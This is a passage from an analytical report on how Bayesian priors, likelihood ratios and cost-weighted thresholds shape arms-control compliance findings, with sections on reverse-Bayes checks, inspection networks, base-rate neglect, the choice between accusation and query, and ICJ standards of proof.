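The alarm multiplies both governments' estimated odds of a violation by 95, so the suspicious government's odds remain 111 times the trusting government's. The gap between their estimated probabilities, however, grows from about 10 percentage points to about 83. Both governments have given the alarm the same weight, though the wider gap could easily make an onlooker think that one of them is ignoring it.

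A second alarm, with errors independent of the first, would raise the trusting government's estimate of the probability of a violation to 90% and the suspicious government's to 99.9%. The two would then nearly agree, but treaty monitoring seldom supplies evidence that strong.

O'Neill argued that in the American dispute of the 1980s over Soviet compliance, the Reagan administration and its critics could have agreed on the strength of the evidence and still rationally disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was complying. An analyst who has always believed that the other side wants to keep a treaty will need much stronger evidence to conclude that it is cheating than an analyst who distrusts it. "Each is being consistent," O'Neill writes. He adds that the prior may come from real experience of the other side's goals and political culture, so he does not regard it as mere prejudice.

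He credits the idea to two political scientists, Robert Jervis and Stephen Meyer. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, observed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. He argued that this is not necessarily irrational. Someone who believes that the Russians are aggressive has a logical reason to suspect their proposals, and a scientist who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would make no progress. But the habit can also cause mistakes. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande dismissed a shift in a star's position as an error, and so missed the planet Neptune. In Jervis's political example, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each fitted Nazi actions into his own hypothesis. Churchill turned out to be right, but Jervis saw no basic difference in how the two men used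 evidence.

Jervis still thought some priors were better than others. He expected scholars and officials to err more often by clinging to an established view than by abandoning it too readily. "We have different priors" can therefore be a correct account of a disagreement or an excuse for not listening. One check is to ask each government what evidence would change its mind. A government that puts the probability of cheating at one in a million would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds. If no monitoring system could produce such evidence, then in practice monitoring cannot change that government's mind.

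Meyer (1984), in *Verification and risk in arms control*, applied similar reasoning to whole treaties. He concluded that the criteria for an adequately verifiable treaty change with the political environment, so verifiability is not a fixed, objective quality. A government that was satisfied with its satellites in a friendly decade may find them inadequate in a hostile one, although h and f have stayed the same. Meyer wanted governments to ask whether undetected cheating would threaten them more than an unrestricted arms build-up would.

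Finding out why two governments' priors differ shows whether sharing evidence could help. If the suspicious government has an intercepted telephone call, it can share it, and the trusting government can raise its prior. If both have read the same files and weigh them differently, sharing won't help. Governments may also mean different things by the same prior. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, splits the prior among three types of treaty partner: violators, compliers and "deterrables", who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Two governments that both put the chance of cheating at 10% may disagree about whether they face a violator or a deterrable, and they will then want different monitoring.

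### Whether a political prior belongs in a compliance finding

The argument for using everything known about a state is that ignoring it wastes evidence. Suppose 99 states each have a prior of 0.1% and one has a prior of 10%. An agency that treats them all alike must give each the average prior, about 0.2%, and treat any alarm as 16% likely to be true. That is nearly twice the correct figure for the 99 states and less than a fifth of the correct figure for the other one.

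Anyone who leaves out the prior and treats the alarm as near-proof of guilt is in effect assuming a prior of about 50%, which is higher than either government's prior in the example.

On the other hand, a government that uses a political prior judges states partly on their reputation. If two equally honest states set off identical false alarms, the estimated probability of cheating is 8.7% for the one with a prior of 0.1% and 91% for the one with a prior of 10%, although nothing either state did that year accounts for the difference. The error can also compound. If a government accuses a state largely because of its reputation, and the accusation becomes part of that reputation, the next alarm starts from a higher prior although nobody has learned anything new.

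Officials can also choose the prior to suit a policy. With the running alarm, an official who wants to announce a 90% probability of cheating need only claim a prior of about 9%, and one who wants to keep the figure below 10% can claim about 0.1%. Historical records are usually too thin to refute either prior. SIPRI's study of verification, by Allan Krass, describes a similar manoeuvre. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but one analysis found that many of its officials opposed such a ban in principle, and other analysts made a strong case that it would be highly verifiable. According to the study's preface, people who argue about verification are often really arguing about whether they want arms control.

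The objections to using a prior are strongest for a public finding that other states have to accept, because those states can check a satellite image but not one government's private estimate of how likely another is to cheat. A government deciding how to protect itself has a much stronger case for using all its information, since it suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. This suggests using the prior to decide how to respond but leaving it out of the technical report.

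### Reporting only the likelihood ratio

Under that compromise, the technical staff report only the likelihood ratio, and officials supply the prior. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a similar test that the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence ran in 1967, using the evidence from 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The starting odds were 1 to 10 as of January 1962. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles to another country, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of the more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba.

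The analysts then gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio, and discounted it if they doubted the source. Friction between Cuban and Soviet leaders counted slightly against the missile hypothesis (1 to 1.2), and Cuban boasts that something would change in September counted slightly in favour (1.5 to 1). By mid-September the odds had risen to 1 to 3, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

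Zlotnick noticed that the result depended heavily on the starting odds. Even a massive collection effort had yielded only a few separate pieces of evidence, and he suggested that perhaps the best an analyst could do was say how far the evidence had shifted the odds. By early October the evidence had multiplied the odds by ten. A reader who accepts the analysts' ratios would reach a probability of 9% from starting odds of 1 to 100, or 91% from even odds. The exercise is only weak evidence that the method would have foreseen the crisis, because in 1967 everyone knew that the missiles had been there.

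A likelihood ratio of 95 will not settle the argument between the trusting and the suspicious government, because the probability of a violation also depends on the assumed rate of cheating. The ratio is also easy to misread, since "an alarm is 95 times more probable if they are cheating" sounds very like "the odds are 95 to 1 that they are cheating".

The likelihood ratio also depends partly on political judgments. O'Neill remarks that both of its probabilities draw on general information about the other side. The detection probability, for example, depends on how a state would cheat. With the earlier figures of 0.95 for careless violations and 0.2 for well-hidden ones, the alarm's likelihood ratio is 95 for a state that would be careless and only 20 for one that would hide its violations well. The ratio also depends on which innocent explanation is chosen. Zlotnick's analysts compared strategic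 missiles with a large increase in other military aid, and a comparison with no increase at all would have given different ratios.

An analyst who rates a refugee's sighting of missiles as unreliable because missiles in Cuba seem unlikely has let the prior affect the rating of the evidence, and will count the prior twice. Zlotnick avoids this by setting aside whether the report is true and asking how much more likely such a report would be if missiles were coming than if they weren't. Disputes about this ratio are still usually easier to settle than disputes about the prior, because engineers can test equipment and analysts can compare past reports with what later came to light. In these examples, the two assumptions about concealment change the ratio by a factor of about five, while the two governments' prior odds differ by a factor of 111.

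### Reporting results over a range of priors

Officials who can't agree on a prior can still work out what each proposed prior implies. The table shows the results for a single alarm with a likelihood ratio of 95 and for two alarms with independent errors.

| Prior | PPV after one alarm | PPV after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 97.8% |
| 1% | 49% | 98.9% |
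| 2% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |

After one alarm, the response depends almost entirely on the choice of prior. After two, the probability of a violation is at least 80% in every row, so a government that would act at 80% would act whichever prior it believed. Officials can use a table like this to check whether they need to settle the dispute over the prior before they spend months on it.

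A range of priors from 0% to 100% always gives a positive predictive value (PPV) from 0% to 100%, whatever the evidence. It is better for staff to report the PPV at the lowest and highest priors that the governments or factions wrote down before the alarm, and at the rate that the historical record suggests. A faction whose figure is far from that rate should have to explain why the accused state is so unusual.

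Staff can vary the likelihood ratio in the same way. With priors from 0.1% to 10% and ratios from 50 to 200, the PPV runs from 5% to 96%, which is not much wider than the range from the priors alone, so studying the state further would do more to settle the matter than studying the sensors further. For similar reasons, Zlotnick recommended going through the evidence several times with different figures. If one pass contradicted the rest, the analysts would have to find out why, and then either reject its figures as unreasonable or rethink the subject.

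### Working backwards from the conclusion

The calculation also runs in reverse. Instead of choosing a prior and computing the PPV, an analyst can take a conclusion that someone has already stated and compute the prior that it requires. Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis. Rearranging the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives

prior odds needed = odds of the conclusion ÷ likelihood ratio

A 95% probability is odds of 19 to 1. Dividing 19 by the likelihood ratio of 95 gives prior odds of 0.2, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of 1 in 6.

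| Claim about the running alarm | Prior that the claim requires |
|---|---|
| Violation is less than 5% likely | Below about 1 in 1,800 |
| Violation is less than 10% likely | Below about 1 in 860 |
| Violation is more likely than not | Above 1 in 96 |
| Violation is at least 75% likely | At least about 1 in 33 |
| Violation is at least 90% likely | At least about 1 in 12 |
| Violation is at least 95% likely | At least 1 in 6 |

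Working out the prior implied by an official's confidence is a good way to question that confidence, because it turns a vague dispute about trust into a number that people can compare with the record. Under nuclear safeguards, there has been about one formal finding of non-compliance per 830 state-years. An official who says that the alarm makes a violation 95% likely is claiming that, before the alarm sounded, this state was about 140 times as likely as an average one to begin a violation that year. That claim may be defensible for a few states, but it is hard to defend if the official can say only that the state is unfriendly.

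If the monitoring is new, the right prior for an average state is the prevalence of violations, estimated earlier at 1.2% if violations last ten years. This is above 1 in 96 (about 1.04%), the prior needed for an alarm to be more likely true than false.

The same test applies to governments that defend a friendly state. A government that dismisses the alarm as less than 5% likely to be true is assuming a prior probability of cheating below 1 in 1,800, which is less than half the general rate. It should be able to explain why this state is so much less likely to cheat than others.

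Working backwards can't show which prior is correct, and a dishonest official can use the table to find the prior he needs. Having each side write down its prior beforehand gives some protection, because a sudden move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6 would then be visible.

### Networks with bounded probabilities

One prior is easy to vary by hand, but varying them all by hand is impractical in a model with dozens of uncertain quantities, where raising one may push the result up or down depending on the others. In *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, Beaumont and Huth replace exact probabilities with symbols and set limits on them. The resulting network represents every ordinary network whose probabilities satisfy those limits, and a program searches for the highest and lowest values that any result can take.

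The paper's introductory example concerns a wet lawn. If the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the sprinkler is half as likely to be on as it is to rain, the probability that the lawn is wet ranges from 0.157 to 0.353. The claim that the lawn has a less than 0.3 probability of being wet is therefore true for some permitted values and false for others. People who disagree about the probability of rain can still accept any claim that is true for all the permitted values.

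The main case is an inspection between two fictitious countries, which resembles an exercise that Britain and Norway explored in 2007. The host presents a sealed box and declares that it holds a nuclear weapon. Inspectors may not look inside, so they use an "information barrier", a radiation detector that reveals only a green or red light. The light is green if the detector finds plutonium with the right mix of isotopes, and red otherwise. The host supplies a pool of these devices. The inspectors choose one or two to use and take away some of the unused ones to check for tampering, a step known as authentication.

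The network's central variable is a node labelled "Is the Host cheating?" If the answer is yes, another node gives the probability of each method: tampering with the devices, presenting a substitute source of plutonium, or both. Beaumont and Huth let these three probabilities take any positive values that added up to one, instead of guessing them. The probability that the inspectors would find tampering ranged from almost zero to 0.197. It was lowest when the host relied on a substitute source alone, because there was no tampering to find. It stayed within 0.01 of the maximum only if the probability of that method was below about 5%. Beaumont and Huth concluded that the inspectors should also have a portal monitor, which checks for radioactive material going in or out of the building.

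Beaumont and Huth also asked whether inspectors should authenticate one device or five, without assuming a known level of inspector skill. If the host was cheating, authenticating five could raise the probability of finding tampering by as much as 0.307 or lower it by as much as 0.071. Authenticating five was worse only if the inspectors were very good at checking a single device and very poor at checking five. When Beaumont and Huth assumed high skill in both cases, five was always better, by between 0.028 and 0.142. Two countries could accept that conclusion without agreeing on exactly how skilled the inspectors were.

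Beaumont and Huth also found that pools of 10 and 20 devices always supported the same decision if inspectors required a probability of at least 0.2592 before concluding that there had been tampering. This comparison is less informative, because the probability seems never to reach that level with either pool, so neither would ever support a conclusion of tampering.

A final test measured how much small errors in the inspectors' assumed skill could distort the results. The sensitivity value was between 1.17 and 3.58 for every permitted mix of cheating methods; a value below 1 would have meant that such errors hardly mattered. It was therefore worth collecting better data on the inspectors' skill, whatever they believed about the host's methods.

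None of these runs put limits on the probability assigned to "Is the Host cheating?" Two governments could set limits of 0.1% and 10%, but for the alarm in the running example they would only get back the range from 8.7% to 91%. Bounds are more helpful for designing inspections, because the number of devices to authenticate depends mainly on what would happen if the host cheated. People with very different views of the host can therefore agree on that number, but a verdict on whether the host has cheated still depends on the prior.

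### How people handle base rates

All these methods depend on officials taking the base rate into account once they have it, and experiments give good reason to doubt that they will. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 people at Harvard's teaching hospitals (20 medical students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior ones) about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. The question was how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. Assuming that the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 gave the most common one, 95%.

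Those 27 seem to have subtracted the false positive rate from 100% and ignored how rare the disease was. An official who made the same mistake with the alarm in the running example would announce a 99% probability of a violation.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are presented. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type in various formats. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used ordinary probabilities, and in 46% when the problems used what the psychologists called natural frequencies.

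Natural frequencies are counts made by starting with a whole population and splitting it step by step, as with the 10,000 cases that introduced this report's alarm example. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (2018) repeats Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's example of breast cancer screening, in which 80 women with cancer and 950 without it test positive. Adding the two numbers shows that 80 of the 1,030 positive results are correct. The counts already include the base rate, so readers don't have to remember to apply it separately.

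Later research confirmed that natural frequencies help but found lower success overall. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. Average success in McDowell and Jacobs's published meta-analysis was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that diagrams raised those figures to 26% and 47%. Even with both natural frequencies and diagrams, about half of the people got the answer wrong.

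Weber and colleagues asked people to write down their working, and found that many converted the counts back into percentages and then went wrong. They suspect this is a habit from school. Arithmetic is another obstacle, even for undergraduates. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015) cites evidence that success drops sharply once a problem needs more than one numerical step. Chapman and Liu tested 342 college students in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009), and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

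Training helps more. Gigerenzer, the best-known advocate of natural frequencies, reports in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from probabilities what a positive mammogram meant, and 87% could after learning to translate the probabilities into counts. Part of the benefit lasts. In a study that Fenwick and colleagues review, medical students took a one-hour class. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to use counts solved the problems, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula.

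People can also make the opposite mistake and give evidence too little weight. In experiments at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick describes, people received a series of reports and judged how much more likely each one was if war was coming than if it wasn't. When a person's judgements together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, that person typically gave odds of only 2 to 1. So officials may overreact to a single striking alarm and still react too little to a long run of modest clues.

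### Presenting an alarm to officials

Given these results, staff shouldn't hand officials a detection probability, a false alarm probability and a prior and expect them to combine the three. They should do the arithmetic themselves and present the result as counts, once for each of the disputed priors. For the running alarm, a notice might read:

If 1 in 1,000 cases like this is a violation, the system would raise about 109 alarms in 10,000 cases, of which nine or ten would be true and about 100 false. If 1 in 10 is a violation, it would raise about 1,040 alarms, of which about 950 would be true and 90 false. An alarm is more likely to be true than false only if you put the chance of a violation above 1 in 96 before it sounded.

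A tree diagram beside the text should split the 10,000 cases into violations and compliance, and then split each group into alarms and silence. The phrase "99% accurate" should not appear near it, because many readers will take 99% as the probability that an alarm is true, the same mistake the Harvard doctors made with 95%. When several pieces of evidence arrive over months, staff should multiply the likelihood ratios and keep a running total, since people who combine evidence by intuition tend to update much less than their own judgements of each piece imply.

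The notice should also identify who holds each prior and on what grounds. In the experiments, the base rate was given and nobody had reason to question it, whereas the two governments disagree about "cases like this". Clear counts can make a doubtful prior look like an established fact. The last sentence of the notice offers some protection against this by letting readers who accept neither government's figure apply their own.

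## Choosing between accusation, query and no action

Whether an alarm is 8.7% or 91% likely to be true, the probability alone can't settle how an official should respond, because the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. A government that accuses an innocent state may wreck a useful treaty, while one that stays silent about a real violation may later face weapons it never prepared for. Ifft had seen both mistakes. He recalled in 2005 that some people during the Cold War were too willing to see nuclear explosions in earthquakes, but that the problem by then seemed to be a reluctance to face unpleasant evidence.

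### The accusation threshold

Suppose for now that a government can only accuse or stay silent. O'Neill gives a value to each of the four possible outcomes: accusing a violator, accusing a compliant state, and staying silent about either. The government should accuse if accusing has the higher average value, weighted by probability. Besides the probabilities, the decision depends on two harms. The harm of a false accusation is how much worse it is to accuse a compliant state than to leave it alone. The harm of a missed violation is how much worse it is to stay silent about a violator than to accuse it.

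Let p be the probability of a violation after the alarm. On average, silence costs p times the cost of a missed violation, and accusation costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false accusation. The two are equal at

p* = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

Above this accusation threshold, accusing does less harm on average than staying silent. If a false accusation does 40 units of harm and a missed violation does 100, p* is 40/140, or 28.6%. Only the ratio of the two harms affects the result. With these values, a government should accuse when the probability of a violation is above 28.6%, even if it thinks the state is probably innocent, because missing a violation would be two and a half times as bad as making a false charge. If the two harms were equal, as in O'Neill's numerical example, p* would be 50%.

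O'Neill distinguishes "ambiguity", which is uncertainty about what to believe, from "ambivalence", which is uncertainty about what to do. Ambiguity is greatest when the probability of a violation, p, is 50%, while ambivalence is greatest when p equals the government's decision threshold, p*. A government with a threshold of 28.6% that puts p at 50% can therefore be completely unsure whether the other side cheated and still have an easy decision, because p is well above its threshold.

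The rule also determines how strong the evidence must be. The threshold odds of a violation equal the harm from a false accusation divided by the harm from a missed violation, which is 0.4 here. Dividing 0.4 by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio needed to justify an accusation. For a government that assumes a 0.1% prior probability of cheating, that ratio is about 400, but the alarm in the running example has a ratio of only 95.

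A government's response depends on both how likely it thinks the other side is to cheat and how much harm it expects from a wrong decision, so an observer can't infer one from its behaviour without knowing the other. A government that accuses on weak evidence may think cheating is likely, or it may think cheating is unlikely but would be catastrophic. O'Neill adds that it may not value the treaty much and so would lose little by making a false charge.

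### Adding a query

Besides accusing another state or staying silent, most governments can ask questions, take more measurements or request an inspection. Doctors have a similar choice when they suspect a disease but aren't sure enough to treat it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculated two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should run the test and use the result to decide whether to treat. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

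In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the rule in Chow's model: the system should abstain when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the loss from abstaining. The loss from abstaining is the same whatever the truth is. A query can also return a wrong answer, so the medical version is the closer match.

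Assume that a query costs 2 in staff time and goodwill, confirms 80% of real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of innocent cases. The government accuses if the query confirms the violation, and otherwise drops the matter. Its expected loss then has three parts:

- 2 for the query itself;
- 20p for missed violations, because the query misses 20% of them and each costs 100;
- 0.8(1 − p) for false accusations, because 2% of innocent cases lead to one and each costs 40.

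The total is 2.8 + 19.2p, to set against the other two options:

| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No action | 100p |
| Query | 2.8 + 19.2p |
| Accusation | 40(1 − p) |

No action and a query have the same expected loss when 100p = 2.8 + 19.2p, which gives p = 3.5%. A query and an accusation have the same expected loss when 2.8 + 19.2p = 40(1 − p), which gives p = 63%. So the government should do nothing when p is below 3.5%, query when it is between 3.5% and 63%, and accuse when it is above 63%.

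A query is worth making only if its result could change what the government does, and throughout this range it could. At the bottom of the range, a confirmation raises p from 3.5% to 59%, well above p*. At the top, a failure to confirm lowers p from 63% to 26%, just below p*.

If the query never made mistakes, the government should use it whenever the probability of guilt is between 2% and 95%. The query's errors narrow that range a great deal, mostly at the top, where the government would risk a one in five chance of clearing a state that is probably guilty. Even a query this unreliable would be worth making at some probabilities as long as the loss from making it stayed below about 22, which is more than half the loss from a false accusation.

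Delay can matter more than the price of a query, because a violator may use the time. If waiting for the answer does 10 units of extra harm whenever the violation is real, the range in which a query is the best choice shrinks to between 4% and 54%. Ifft notes that media furor sometimes made governments feel forced to pronounce on a compliance issue before anyone had properly analysed the data. That pressure also makes a query less attractive, though it is unrelated to what the other state is doing.

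### The response to the running alarm

The four priors from the original example lead to three different responses:

| Prior | PPV | Loss from no action | Loss from a query | Loss from accusation | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 39.6 | No action |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 8.7 | 4.5 | 36.5 | Query |
| 1% | 49% | 49 | 12.2 | 20.4 | Query |
| 10% | 91% | 91 | 20.3 | 3.5 | Accusation |

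If the government in the third row could only accuse or do nothing, it would accuse, because the 49% probability that the alarm is true is above the 28.6% threshold. Sending a query instead cuts its expected loss from 20.4 to 12.2.

A disagreement about the prior affects the response only if the two priors fall on different sides of a threshold. Officials can check this by calculating the prior that corresponds to each threshold. The lower threshold of 3.5% corresponds to a prior of about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,600, and the upper threshold of 63% corresponds to about 1.7%, or 1 in 57. Two governments with priors of 0.1% and 1% should therefore both query, even though their priors differ tenfold. A government with a prior of 3% should accuse, although its prior is only three times that of the government at 1%.

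Any rule of this kind requires knowing only which range the probability falls in. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains for Chow's rule, a system that decides whenever the probability is above 0.8 does not need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. Officials who agree that their case falls in the middle range can therefore send the query and postpone their argument about the prior, which the answer may make irrelevant.

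In nuclear safeguards, most of the PPV estimates from past cases fall in the range where a query is the right response. The PPV is 10% at the recorded rate of formal findings and 54% if only a tenth of violations were ever detected. A query is the right response at both values, so for an average state the unknown share of undetected violations doesn't change the response, even though it changes the prior by a factor of ten. It could change the response to a state with features that raise its prior further.

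The trusting government, with a prior of 0.1%, should query, and the suspicious one, with a prior of 10%, should accuse. But their disagreement is now narrower, because the suspicious government only has to lower its prior to 1.7%, rather than 0.1%, to agree to a query.

An official who gives the two governments' priors equal weight should average the priors, which gives 5.05%, and then update on the alarm, which gives 83% and therefore an accusation. Averaging the two PPVs instead gives 50% and a query, but this is a mistake because it ignores that the alarm is itself some evidence for the suspicious view, since alarms are more common if violations are common.

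### Responding to unlikely violations and tolerating likely ones

At a prior of 0.1%, more than nine alarms in ten are false, which is a good reason not to accuse anyone, but querying is still better than doing nothing. Of 100 such alarms, about nine are true. Ignoring them all gives a total loss of about 870. Accusing every time gives about 3,650, nearly all of it from false accusations. Querying every time gives about 447, roughly half the loss from ignoring the alarms. That total includes 200 for the queries, about 174 for the one or two violations they miss, and about 73 for the one or two innocent states they wrongly confirm as violators.

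A government may have good reason not to accuse a state that has probably broken the rules, especially if the violation is trivial. If overlooking a late report carries a loss of 2 and a false accusation still carries a loss of 40, p* rises to 95%. A query that also carries a loss of 2 is never worth making, because it could prevent a loss of at most 2. The alarm in the running example would justify an accusation only if the government's prior were above 17%.

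IGGS's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), by a group of diplomats, lawyers and scientists, says that no violation should be ignored but that not all should be treated equally. The law of treaties similarly distinguishes a "material breach", which violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose and entitles another party to suspend or end the treaty's operation in relation to the violator. Ifft instead divides violations by their consequences: those that are technical or unintentional, those that become politically important without much substance, and those that have real military significance.

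President Reagan's administration took a harder line, telling Congress in 1985 that it would accept nothing less than strict compliance with every provision. Applied literally, this policy treats even a trivial violation as very harmful. Ifft has some sympathy for zero tolerance, since small violations can set a bad precedent and encourage larger ones. But he points out that technical violations are so widespread that such a policy would catch many countries, including the United States. A government should still include the precedent when it estimates the harm from a missed violation. It should also avoid setting that estimate too low because, according to IGGS, a record of apparently small breaches, such as refusing an inspector access, could itself amount to a material breach.

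A state may also choose not to accuse a serious violator if the treaty is worth more than the accusation would achieve. The figures so far include no loss from a correct accusation. Suppose instead that a correct accusation would end the treaty, at a loss of 70, because the treaty also limits other weapons and the violator still observes those limits. Accusing a violator then saves only 30 of the 100, and p* rises to 40/70, or 57%. If the loss from ending the treaty were 100 or more, even certainty of a violation would not justify an accusation.

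A government in that position can still try to stop the violation. Ifft suggests borrowing an approach from civil lawsuits, in which a party sometimes agrees to stop doing something without admitting guilt or accepting punishment. He thinks persuading the offender to stop should perhaps be the highest priority, ahead of establishing blame.

### Disputed and unstated costs

The figures of 40 and 100 are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones as an engineer measures a false alarm probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises the same difficulty for computer systems that can decline to answer. Rules that minimise total cost rely on cost information that is usually unknown in practice. For treaties, officials can at least check how much the answer depends on the figures. The following table keeps the same query and varies the two costs:

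| Cost of a false accusation | Cost of a missed violation | p* without a query | Range for a query | Response at a 0.1% prior | Response at a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 2.7% to 26% | Query | Accusation |
| 40 | 100 | 29% | 3.5% to 63% | Query | Query |
| 200 | 100 | 67% | 7% to 90% | Query | Query |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 32% to 90% | No action | Query |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 0.35% to 16% | Query | Accusation |

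In the first three rows, the harm from a false accusation increases twentyfold. The upper limit for a query rises from 26% to 90%, but the lower limit rises only from 2.7% to 7%. People who disagree about how much harm a false accusation does will therefore disagree about when to accuse, but much less about when to query. The lower limit depends mainly on the harm from a missed violation, as the last two rows show.

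*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and treaty priors certainly do. A PPV of 60% is only just inside the range for a query, and a slightly higher prior would move it out of that range. Near a limit, though, the two neighbouring responses have almost the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one does little harm if the estimate is only slightly off. Large losses come from priors that are wrong by a factor of ten or more.

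States also differ in how much harm they expect from a missed violation. A neighbour of the suspected violator may rate it at 1,000, while a distant trading partner rates it at 10. Given the same alarm and a shared prior of 1%, the neighbour should accuse and the trading partner should query, according to the table. Neither is mistaken, and more evidence about the sensors would lead them to the same response only if it pushed the probability of a violation above 90% or close to zero.

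False accusations damage the accuser's credibility, a loss that is easy to leave out of the calculation because it comes later. Suppose one false accusation would cut the chance that allies act on the government's next true one from 90% to 60%, and that their action would be worth 100. If the government expects to need them once more, this adds 30 to the loss from a false accusation. The accusation threshold then rises from 28.6% to 41%, and the upper limit for a query from 63% to 75%. Ifft concluded that after the United States and its allies failed to find the weapons they had alleged in Iraq, most of the world would trust respected international bodies more than any single country. This suggests that the loss can be large and lasting. Silence can also affect reputation, since it may lead other states to expect that they can cheat without consequences.

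Making a public case may also require evidence that a government wants to keep secret. Showing an intercepted message can reveal to the other side how to avoid the next interception, and this loss occurs whether the accusation is true or false. If the loss is 15, the accusation threshold rises from 28.6% to 39%. Ifft expects intelligence services to make such disclosures only rarely, as when Adlai Stevenson showed satellite images of Cuba at the United Nations in 1962. A government may therefore be sure enough to accuse in private but unwilling to do so in public.

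A government can't easily publish how it weighs false accusations against missed violations either. If it announced a threshold of 28.6%, it would be admitting that it is willing to accuse states it believes are probably innocent, and its accusations would lose credibility. An official might also have to assign a value to a neighbour's security. The threshold for a public charge may therefore have to be much higher than the threshold for private precautions, so a government can sensibly begin to protect itself long before it accuses anyone.

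Outsiders can still test a government's position by working backwards to the judgement it implies, as they can with priors. Accusing at a PPV of 8.7% implies that a missed violation is at least 10.5 times as bad as a false accusation, while saying nothing at a PPV of 91% implies that a false accusation is at least 10.6 times as bad as a missed violation. Either judgement could be right in a particular case, but anyone who relies on one should be able to explain why.

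The parties can also settle part of this before an alarm. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks for verifying how countries use AI chips, they would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. A government would then find it harder to change its view of a breach's seriousness after learning who had committed it, though a wrong response could still harm some parties more than others.

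### Legal standards of proof

Courts also have to decide how sure they must be before they hold a state responsible. The closest comparison is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Ifft notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly mentions taking disputes there. Neither the court's Statute nor its Rules set a standard of proof, according to *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (Farnelli, 2022). Scholars have found three standards in its decisions: evidence that the other side hasn't rebutted (*prima facie* proof), evidence stronger than the other side's (the preponderance of evidence), and evidence that establishes a fact to near-certainty (proof beyond reasonable doubt).

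Under the cost rule, the preponderance standard corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is right if the two mistakes are equally bad. Proof beyond reasonable doubt has no fixed number, but if it means 95%, a false finding is 19 times as bad as a missed violation. These conversions are rough, and Farnelli reports general agreement that "probability" in this setting is a legal concept, not a mathematical one. Even so, the example threshold of 28.6% is too low for any court that requires a disputed fact to be more probable than not.

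The ICJ demands more certainty for "charges of exceptional gravity". In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain relied on a witness who indicated that two Yugoslav ships had loaded mines like those later found in Albanian waters. The court held that this evidence was not conclusive, because nothing showed that those ships had laid the mines. In its judgments on genocide in Bosnia and Croatia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence.

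The International Court of Justice applies its standard of proof less consistently in disputes about the use of force, which are closer to arms control. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States had to show that Iran had attacked its ships. The court never called this a charge of exceptional gravity, and it referred at one point to the balance of evidence. Yet it rejected the claim that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship, calling the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins urged the court to state what standard it required for which facts.

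The court returned to the question on 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (ICJ, 2026), a case about the treatment of the Rohingya minority. The lawyer Marko Milanovic reports in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the court kept the "fully conclusive" standard and confirmed that the certainty required depends on the seriousness of the allegation. Agreement on the standard didn't produce agreement on whether the evidence met it, and the judges split 9 to 6 over proof of genocidal intent. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, observes that they agreed that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference, though other intents could exist alongside it, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Milanovic thinks that the majority assessed the evidence more flexibly than the court had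 in the past, and that the arguments for and against doing so stem partly from ideological priors that affect every judge.

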